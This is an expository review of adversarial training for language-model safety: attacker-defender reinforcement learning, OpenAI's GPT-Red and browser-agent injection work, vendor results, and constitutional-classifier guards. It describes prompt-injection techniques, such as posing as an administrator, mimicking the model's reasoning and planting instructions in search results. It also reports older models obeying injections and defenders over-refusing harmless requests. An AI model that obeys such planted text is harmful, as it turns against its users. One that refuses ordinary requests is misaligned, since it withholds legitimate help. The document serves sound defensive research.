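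Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and outputs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose an attacker writes eight prompts for one harmful request, and the two that succeed earn 1 while the others earn 0. The successes get $A_i = 1.73$ and the failures get $-0.58$. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, the rewards don't differ and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

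The attacker and defender need to be fairly evenly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when neither model had trained for the contest beforehand, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. In their method, AdvGRPO, the attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Without this head start, the success rate of attacks on the finished defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in adversarial wording, averaged over three runs. The runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 17 points) that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

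Wen and colleagues had a more basic problem. An ordinary model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained theirs on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks and let it discover them through reward. Their defender was harder to train. It refused most plain harmful requests and complied with most disguised ones, so the replies within each group varied little, and GRPO got it to refuse only 48% of the disguised requests. They then sampled many replies, kept the best refusals and trained the model to imitate them, mixing in ordinary requests with helpful answers.

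When a reward is the sum of several parts, a part that varies little can have almost no effect. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both rescale each part within each group of replies before adding the parts together. As a result, if every reply in one of Yang and colleagues' groups either refuses the injection or obeys it, a penalty of 8 leads to the same update as a penalty of 1. The larger penalty matters only when some replies fall in between.

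*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. All three start as copies of the same model and take turns learning. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and useful. A panel of other models supplies the labels that teach the judge to distinguish these three kinds of reply. After training, the judge with 14 billion parameters was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the one with 8 billion and 56.2% for the one with 4 billion. Many of the rewards in the runs with the smaller models must therefore have been wrong.

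The table gives one safety result and one usefulness result for each method. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the XSTest figures show how many of these the model answered.

| Method | What learns | Update rule | Defender | Attack result, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles | REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak 85.9% → 41.1% | XSTest 95.6% → 82.8% |
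| AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues | Two models | Preference optimisation | Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak 85.9% → 8.5% | XSTest 95.6% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two models, attacker with 14 billion parameters | GRPO, rewards rescaled separately | Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak 85.9% → 21.2% | XSTest 95.6% → 93.6% |
| MAGIC, Wen and colleagues | Two models | GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak 70.1% → 19.8% | XSTest 94.0% → 94.5% |
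| TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues | Attacker, defender and judge | GRPO | Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench 31.5% → 4.6% | Instruction following 86.7% → 85.7% |
| CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues | Two models | GRPO, then imitation of good refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Harm score on five unseen attack methods 0.479 → 0.272 | XSTest 44.4% after training |
| CoDeL, Yang and colleagues | Defender, against a search that remembers what worked | GRPO variant, rewards rescaled separately | Qwen2.5-7B | AgentDojo 36.4% → 4.2% | Tasks finished without attack 63.2% → 77.9% |

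Only the results for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO are directly comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their own defender on the same tests as Paulus and colleagues, and reused the scores Paulus and colleagues had reported for the others. Wen and colleagues used a different judge, and on WildJailbreak they measured 70.1% for the same untrained Qwen model that scored 85.9% elsewhere. This gap of nearly 16 points is larger than many of the differences between methods.

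No method is clearly best, even among the comparable results. AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused many more of the harmless XSTest requests than AdvGRPO did. AdvGame did better on WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which have adversarial wording. It answered 94.4% of them, while AdvGRPO with its larger attacker answered 88.8%.

The CHASE defender shows that an easy test of usefulness can be misleading. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, a result that Markasserithodi and colleagues feature in their abstract. But it answered only 44.4% of XSTest, and 8% of the harmless questions about games and fiction. Its score for general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Fictional framings had worked for the attacker, and the defender learned to refuse fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues present this as an understandable trade-off for closing a popular route of attack.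 It is a serious drawback in a general-purpose assistant, and it looks much like the shortcuts that models learn from narrow sets of attacks.

### What a learning attacker adds

Yang and colleagues provide some support for Wallace and colleagues' finding that a learning attacker produces the most robust defender. CoDeL's attacker is a fixed language model, but it works with a search that records which insertion points, methods and wordings have succeeded. It favours injections that take effect late, after the agent has worked normally for several steps. After the agent trained against this adapting attacker, 4.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9.7% after it trained on the fixed attacks. The agent also did fairly well on two suites whose attacks adapt to the defence, where 8.1% and 12.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for the best of the three rival defences.

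When Yang and colleagues kept the defender fixed and let only the search adapt, the search's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. So an attacker can adapt a lot without changing its parameters, if it keeps a record of what worked.

Wen and colleagues got a result less favourable to joint training. Training against a frozen attacker produced a defender with a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than full joint training did, 12.7% against 19.8%. But that defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest, compared with 94.5% for the jointly trained one, and was worse at following ordinary instructions. Training with no attacker, only plain harmful and harmless requests, also gave 12.7%, but the resulting model refused about half of the harmless requests that had adversarial wording.

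In that study, the learning attacker therefore improved the balance between safety and usefulness, but not safety on its own. A plausible reason is that a varied, changing attacker makes crude refusal rules less effective, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this directly. Wallace and colleagues' comparison of frozen and learning attackers reports only robustness, so it can't settle the question. Such studies should compare defenders at the same over-refusal rate, but most so far have not.

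Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether the source of the training attacks matters. They trained one defender on their own attacker's output and another, by the same procedure, on attacks from PAIR, a published method that refines a prompt over repeated attempts. Across five attack methods, including PAIR, the harm score fell by 43.2% for the first defender and 28.6% for the second. Against PAIR alone, on two sets of requests, it fell by only 20% to 28% for the first defender and by 72% to 87% for the second, so a developer who tested only on PAIR would have picked the defender that was weaker overall.

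More rounds also helped, and after three the average harm score of the five attack methods was 76.0% below its original level. Over the same rounds, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%. The defender was refusing the attacks less often, but its answers were vaguer and less convincing, and their harm score fell by about half. The defence would have seemed to be failing if judged by refusals alone. Markasserithodi and colleagues report XSTest results only for the first round, so the later rounds' effect on over-refusal is unknown.

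None of these defenders is close to secure. In a multi-turn test by Wen and colleagues, an automated attacker had ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen model and for 85.4% after training.

Joint training takes more computing, but not prohibitively more. Liu and colleagues found that it took 44% to 48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks, mainly because the system has to write new prompts during training. The number of training examples also grew by half. When they added a phase of ordinary fine-tuning to both methods, the total times were almost identical, at about three and a half hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

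### Keeping the attacks varied

Joint training is useful only while the attacker keeps finding different attacks, and the studies differ on whether it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the attacker drift towards a few framings even though the defender was also learning. One of the failed remedies kept the attacker's token choices varied but did not change its dominant strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrow range of attacks is why the AdvGRPO defender still failed on about 24% of a set of handwritten jailbreaks, which looked quite different from its training attacks.

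Tan and colleagues found that training the attacker and defender together preserved the variety of attacks. They trained four versions of their attacker, varying whether its opponents also learned and whether it was penalised for repeating earlier attacks. They scored variety by how much the attacks differed in wording and meaning, then tried the attacks on two models.

| Attacker training | Variety score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
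|---|---|---|---|
| Learning opponents and repetition penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning opponents only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Repetition penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither feature repeated nearly the same prompt, which worked almost every time on the weaker model and almost never on the stronger one. An attacker can therefore have its highest success rate on an easy target when its prompts are least useful for training a defender.

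Several differences might explain why attacks stayed varied in one loop but not the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker faced a single defender during joint training. Tan and colleagues' attacker also had to beat models from other families, and each of its instructions came with an example of one of nine attack techniques. Removing the extra models weakened the attacker, but Tan and colleagues don't report how this affected variety. The measures of variety also differ. Attacks on many topics could score as varied in wording and meaning while all using the same framing, the kind of repetition that worried Bullwinkel and colleagues.

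OpenAI's experience suggests that the number of defenders matters a lot. In Wallace and colleagues' early runs with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's particular weakness. The same logic applies in the two-by-two game, where an attacker can rely on attack A if it meets only guard B but needs both attacks if it meets both guards.

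Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed against the other defenders, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. GPT-Red itself trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5.

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers against four defenders. They argue that a single attacker and defender collapse onto one strategy, after which neither learns. Every 50 rounds, their system replaces a weak model with an altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two. It ranks models by how often they win and how different they are from their peers. They trained a guard model on jailbreaks in this way, and it cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. WildGuard, a guard model trained on a fixed dataset, reached 8.9%. The two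 guard models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much using a population contributed.

Pahwa and colleagues also explain why a collapse is easy to miss. The defender's reward keeps rising after the attacker stops improving, so the training curve looks the same whether the defender is getting stronger or the attacker has stalled. Ge and colleagues' early results had the same ambiguity. Pahwa and colleagues instead measure progress against an outside attacker kept out of training and against opponents saved from earlier rounds. The defender's score against these opponents doesn't rise just because its current attacker has stopped improving.

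## What adversarial training has done for production models

Most of the defenders in those experiments were small models that no company had shipped. Evidence about models in daily use comes mainly from the companies that train them, and most of it concerns prompt injection. OpenAI has described its methods in the most detail, first for one product and then for a whole line of models.

### The Atlas browser agent

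The agent in ChatGPT Atlas reads web pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser, so a planted instruction could lead it to do almost anything the user can do there. To find such instructions, OpenAI trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before submitting a final version.

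The full record helps the attacker because the harmful goals take many steps. When the goal is a bank transfer, a success-or-failure result comes late and is usually a failure, while the record shows where the attempt went wrong. Like GPT-Red, this attacker has more information than an outsider, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

Most earlier automated attackers could only get a model to produce a certain phrase or take a single wrong action. OpenAI reports that this attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

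When OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, it gave priority to attacks that still worked. It also used records of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, for example in monitoring or in the safety instructions in the model's context. If OpenAI sees a real adversary using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

This December 2025 account gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. It is still good evidence that a company can run the whole cycle on a product and that the attacker finds things people missed. OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where the task doesn't need an account, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling it to take whatever action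 their emails require.

### GPT-Red against people and products

OpenAI published success rates for GPT-Red when it announced the system in July 2026. One test used a replica of the 2025 injection contest, with scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The researchers removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

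This gap partly reflects GPT-Red's access to the defender, which let it test its drafts. Similar access also made GPT-5.5 much more successful than it was with a single untested attack. Training also contributed, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. The target, GPT-5.1, was also fairly weak. It had been trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker.

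In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios where the aim was to steal data. Each attacker could choose which scenario to try next and use what it had learned from earlier ones. Over three runs each, the two did about equally well on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked on the harder ones.

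GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published the result.

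One successful attack on one machine is little evidence of how often such agents fail, but it shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on the real system. A developer could therefore find it the same way before launch. The attack also suggests that training isn't always the best fix. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) advises that application code should check every tool call against what the authenticated user may do. Such a check would probably have stopped the false administrator even if the model had accepted the false claim.

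### How GPT-5.6 performed

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for the reinforcement learning stage of GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. The table lists the main tests of the trained model, with indirect injections first. Some results are the share of attacks the model resisted, and others are the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Test | What differed from training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
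|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Same attacker, but attacks that had worked more often than those used in training | Over 50% resisted, and up to 89%, across the first three tests |
| Withheld datasets | New tasks in familiar areas such as web search | As above |
| Agentic coding | A whole area with no injection training | As above |
| Repeat of the 2025 contest | New scenarios, with GPT-Red adapting its attacks to GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
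| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | New scenarios and human authors | 100% resisted |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | New attacks in withheld environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | A set from an attacker that specialised in them | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.6 scored perfectly against the human attacks, which had nothing to do with GPT-Red, and lowest on the three held-out tests at the top of the table, one of which used GPT-Red's own attacks. Its scores therefore did not fall steadily as the tests moved further from its training, probably because the tests also differ in difficulty. OpenAI had set aside GPT-Red's strongest attacks for testing, whereas the human attacks date from 2025 and nobody adjusted them to GPT-5.6. The perfect score shows that those old attacks no longer work, but it is much weaker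 evidence of what a person could do to GPT-5.6 with time to experiment.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the injections in agentic coding, even though OpenAI had kept agentic coding out of this training. But nearly half could still succeed, and a coding agent can run programs and delete files.

In the repeated contest, the attacker could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, as a determined outsider would. Wallace and colleagues point out that real attackers would do worse than this test suggests, because the test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product. They also ran all the tests with reasoning set roughly to high, so the results may not hold for a version that answers quickly with little reasoning.

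Grading errors also affect the results. The judge recorded one success among the human attacks, but a person who inspected it found that the judge was wrong. If developers check only the recorded successes, their corrections can only make the defence look better, so they should also check some of the attacks that the judge counted as failures.

The last row of the table covers one kind of attack, from its discovery to training against it. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that a model could mistake text written in the style of its own reasoning for thoughts it had already had. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of them, including new ones from an attacker that specialised in the technique. These results don't measure how the model would handle a technique that GPT-Red has never found.

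Wallace and colleagues also print eight randomly chosen attacks with responses from older models and GPT-5.6. In one, a user wanted a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and a search result contained an instruction to have all the fees wired to the attacker's account. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda. GPT-5.6 identified the instruction as malicious and ignored it. In another, the attack asked a coding agent to change a project's test script so that it would download and run a file. GPT-5.5 made the change, while GPT-5.6 ran the original checks directly.

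OpenAI says in its announcement of GPT-Red that these gains came without any loss of normal capabilities, and that tests for over-refusal suggested the model hadn't simply started refusing more. It gives no figures for this. Figures would have been useful because several of the smaller studies found a trade-off between resistance and over-refusal that showed up only on the harder tests of harmless requests.

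### How much of the gain came from training

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in general ability as well as in its training on attacks, and better reasoning alone might help a model recognise that it shouldn't take orders from a web page. To isolate the effect of that training, OpenAI would have to train the model twice, with and without GPT-Red's attacks. It has not published such a comparison, which would be very expensive at this scale.

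It is also unclear when the training began. Wallace and colleagues say in their paper that OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's blog post announcing GPT-Red gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point. This makes the trend across releases harder to interpret, because GPT-5.2 may or may not have had this training.

Attack success fell with each release while OpenAI trained stronger attackers, which is at least consistent with adversarial training having a real effect. On the hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. General ability doesn't seem to be enough by itself to protect a model, since GPT-Red could still break GPT-5.5, OpenAI's most capable model when GPT-Red's training began. TechRepublic found, in figures that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 system card in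 August 2026, that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which is smaller than Sol.

A more serious limitation is that one company built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to an attacker whose output the model had trained on. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6 on six sets of direct injections, five of which came from OpenAI's automated attackers. If those attackers all miss some type of attack, the defender is probably vulnerable to it, and the tests won't reveal that.

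GPT-Red also had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in ChatGPT that August, reports that Sol and Luna were only about as resistant to multi-turn jailbreaks as their recent predecessors. OpenAI called these results provisional and ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results are only roughly comparable with those of the injection tests. Still, they give no sign that resistance to injections also protected the models against jailbreaks.

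A fixed test can quickly stop being useful. In the same card, the August version of Sol scored 100% on OpenAI's collection of known injections in connected apps, but the older GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. OpenAI dropped the test from its next major system card.

### GPT-6 and tests from outside

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continued the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. The failure rate for indirect injections fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

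The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that runs public contests for attacking AI agents. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

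Part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from counting differently, since OpenAI's figure is for a single attempt. But this can't explain all of it. If $\bar{p}$ is the average chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most

$$15\,\bar{p},$$

and it only gets that high if no scenario has more than one success. With OpenAI's 0.21%, the limit is 3.15%. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded on at least 0.57% of attempts, nearly three times OpenAI's rate.

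Astra was more vulnerable to outside attacks than to those from OpenAI's own attacker, and it had also improved less against them, about threefold instead of 18-fold. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a success rate over 15 attempts falls more slowly than a rate for single attempts if failures are concentrated in a few very weak scenarios. But one would expect this pattern if the training helped most against attacks resembling GPT-Red's. A threefold reduction against outside attacks is still substantial.

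A test that OpenAI classes under alignment gave a similar result. An agent was given a browsing task in a setting with a simulated message board for AI agents, where messages encouraged improper actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. Both the messages and the injections were third-party text meant to redirect the agent. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed its improper instructions.

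The message-board result shows that a model can do well on thousands of automatically generated injections and still be easy to mislead in a setting the attacker didn't cover. The 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this behaviour.

The jailbreak tests for Astra were better designed to measure generalisation than those for GPT-5.6. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, half of them from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. It also ran multi-turn attackers that were quite different from those used in training. Even without the classifiers that protect it in use, Astra refused most of the fixed jailbreaks and did better than earlier models against the multi-turn attackers.

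The size of the improvement on the fixed jailbreaks is less informative because OpenAI generated them by attacking its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models were bound to score badly on them. A fairer comparison would give an adaptive attacker the same number of fresh attempts against each model.

Not every later model has matched Astra's injection results. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. If the tests are the same, GPT-6 Sol fails on indirect injections nearly 14 times as often as Astra. A company building an agent on one model therefore can't rely on the score of another model in the same family.

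### Google and Anthropic

More than a year before GPT-Red, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar effort in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025). Automated attacks ran continuously against successive versions of Gemini and adapted to each one. In a typical test, the model retrieved data for a user, such as an email, containing text planted to make the model send private information to the attacker. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind, which made it more resistant without much loss of ability, but adaptive attacks still sometimes succeeded.

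OpenAI's main advance over this kind of work is scale. Wallace and colleagues group the Google study with earlier methods that prompted an attacker model or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much wider range of tasks and against many defenders. The two companies used different tests, so their results can't show how much the extra scale helped.

The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google's current generation of models. The tests use long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and count serious outcomes such as stolen data. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to stress that they work. But its claim also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon had withstood every other benchmark PromptArmor knew of.

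Anthropic's figures are especially useful for showing how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. In February 2026, the company published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. In one of the settings that VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

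About a fifth of the cases held out against all 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in those cases too. Some cases are evidently much harder than others, so a developer can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt average alone. Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, for example, is compatible with anything from 0.21% to 42% of scenarios failing within 200 attempts. The safeguards around Opus 4.6 helped, but more than half of the cases still failed eventually.

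Anthropic's later models did better on at least some tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, although its overall resistance to attacks on agents was close to that of earlier models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It lists this result under Claude Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 but with stricter safeguards. Anthropic has since released two more generations, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

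These results don't measure how much adversarial training contributed. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another company that rewards its models for resisting attacks during reinforcement learning, but the published rates are for finished models, sometimes with safeguards around them. The results also don't support a ranking of Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the companies used different attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts. Even drawing attacks from the same source may not make a ranking fair, because Gray Swan keeps adding new attacks from its contests.

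## Training the classifiers that guard a deployed model

Some of the resistance in those results comes from safeguards around the model. Safety classifiers, or guards, are quicker to retrain than the model because they are usually small and have only one job. A developer who retrains a guard only has to check what it misses and what it blocks by mistake, whereas retraining the main model on new attacks means checking that it still writes code and answers medical questions as well as before. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, fine-tune a guard with 1.7 billion parameters in about six hours on eight H100 processors. If the new version proves worse, they can go back to the old one.

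Repairs to the main model may also generalise less well than repairs to a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers. However, widely used guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are trained on a fixed dataset and aren't updated after release (*DARWIN*, 2026).

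### From written rules to a working guard

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, the blocked items include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed items include explaining high-school chemistry. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution and generates new training data from it.

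A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developer then makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps the original's label, so the guard learns that a forbidden request is still forbidden in another language or inside a role-play. The developer must do the same with harmless examples, or the guard will learn to block anything written in an unusual style.

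Adding the data generated from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%, even though none of that data contained examples of what to block. This is probably because the developer sets the guard's threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable. A guard that confuses cleaning products with weapons needs a lax threshold to stay within that limit, which lets attacks through.

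More attack data doesn't always help. Sharma and colleagues trained their first classifiers partly on attacks from an automated red team, but left these attacks out of an improved version. The red team's "harmless" examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels unclear.

The first system had two guards, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output guard has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token $t$ it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if $p_t$ crosses the threshold. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

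$$\lambda\,L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_t),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the guard becomes more confident in the wrong label. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps to keep the guard from overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In an automated test, the system let harmful information through before cutting off the answer in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

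Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the two guards by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. The guards could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The limits were 5% for both WildChat's single questions and a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

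The check before release should also cover both kinds of error. Ming and colleagues use the $F_1$ score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are correct and $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches. They multiply it by 100. On a test set that is half harmless, a guard that blocked everything would score only 67. Their system releases a retrained guard if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

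### Results of the first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One seemed to, but it had exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending the answer for up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged it.

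The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much too strict for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers against chemical-weapons requests that needed less compute, using a smaller model and a longer list of allowed topics. These classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

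The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% in the paper's abstract describe different systems. Anthropic tested the practical version only with automated attacks, so the study doesn't show that one system could be both usable and resistant to determined human attackers.

Users who ask about topics close to the forbidden subject can also be wrongly blocked much more often than the average across all traffic. The practical guards wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. Larger guards made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

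### Why most alarms are false

As with the judges that score attacks in training, even a very accurate guard raises mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its guard catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The guard would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 would be real.

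Catching the one malicious request the guard misses would add one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms. The guard's score on a balanced test set hides this difference, because its $F_1$ would be above 99 if half the requests were harmful.

A second check can filter out most of the false alarms. It reads only the flagged requests, about 10,100 instead of 10 million, so the developer can use a larger, more expensive model. If it confirms 99% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about half are now real. The drawback is that the second check dismisses one real attack that the first had caught.

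This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models trained on the same examples will probably misclassify some of the same requests, and the second check will then remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

A second check also lets the developer make the first one more sensitive. If a flag only triggers the second check, the first can flag 5% of traffic without annoying users, and fewer attacks will get past it.

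### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which uses this kind of two-stage check. In the earlier design, the output guard never saw the user's prompt, so attackers could get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together as the answer appears. It took 50% more compute to run.

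To reduce compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. This first stage screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second stage. The two-stage system cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone, although a more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe reuses them. At token $t$ it calculates

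$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Because the main model has already done the expensive work, the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

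A harmful answer often starts harmlessly, which makes the probe hard to train. If training penalised the probe for every token where it failed to predict harm, it would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also evaluates it, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination worked better than either part alone. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than the mistakes of two separate classifiers overlapped, so this design comes closer to meeting the base-rate calculation's assumption that errors are unrelated.

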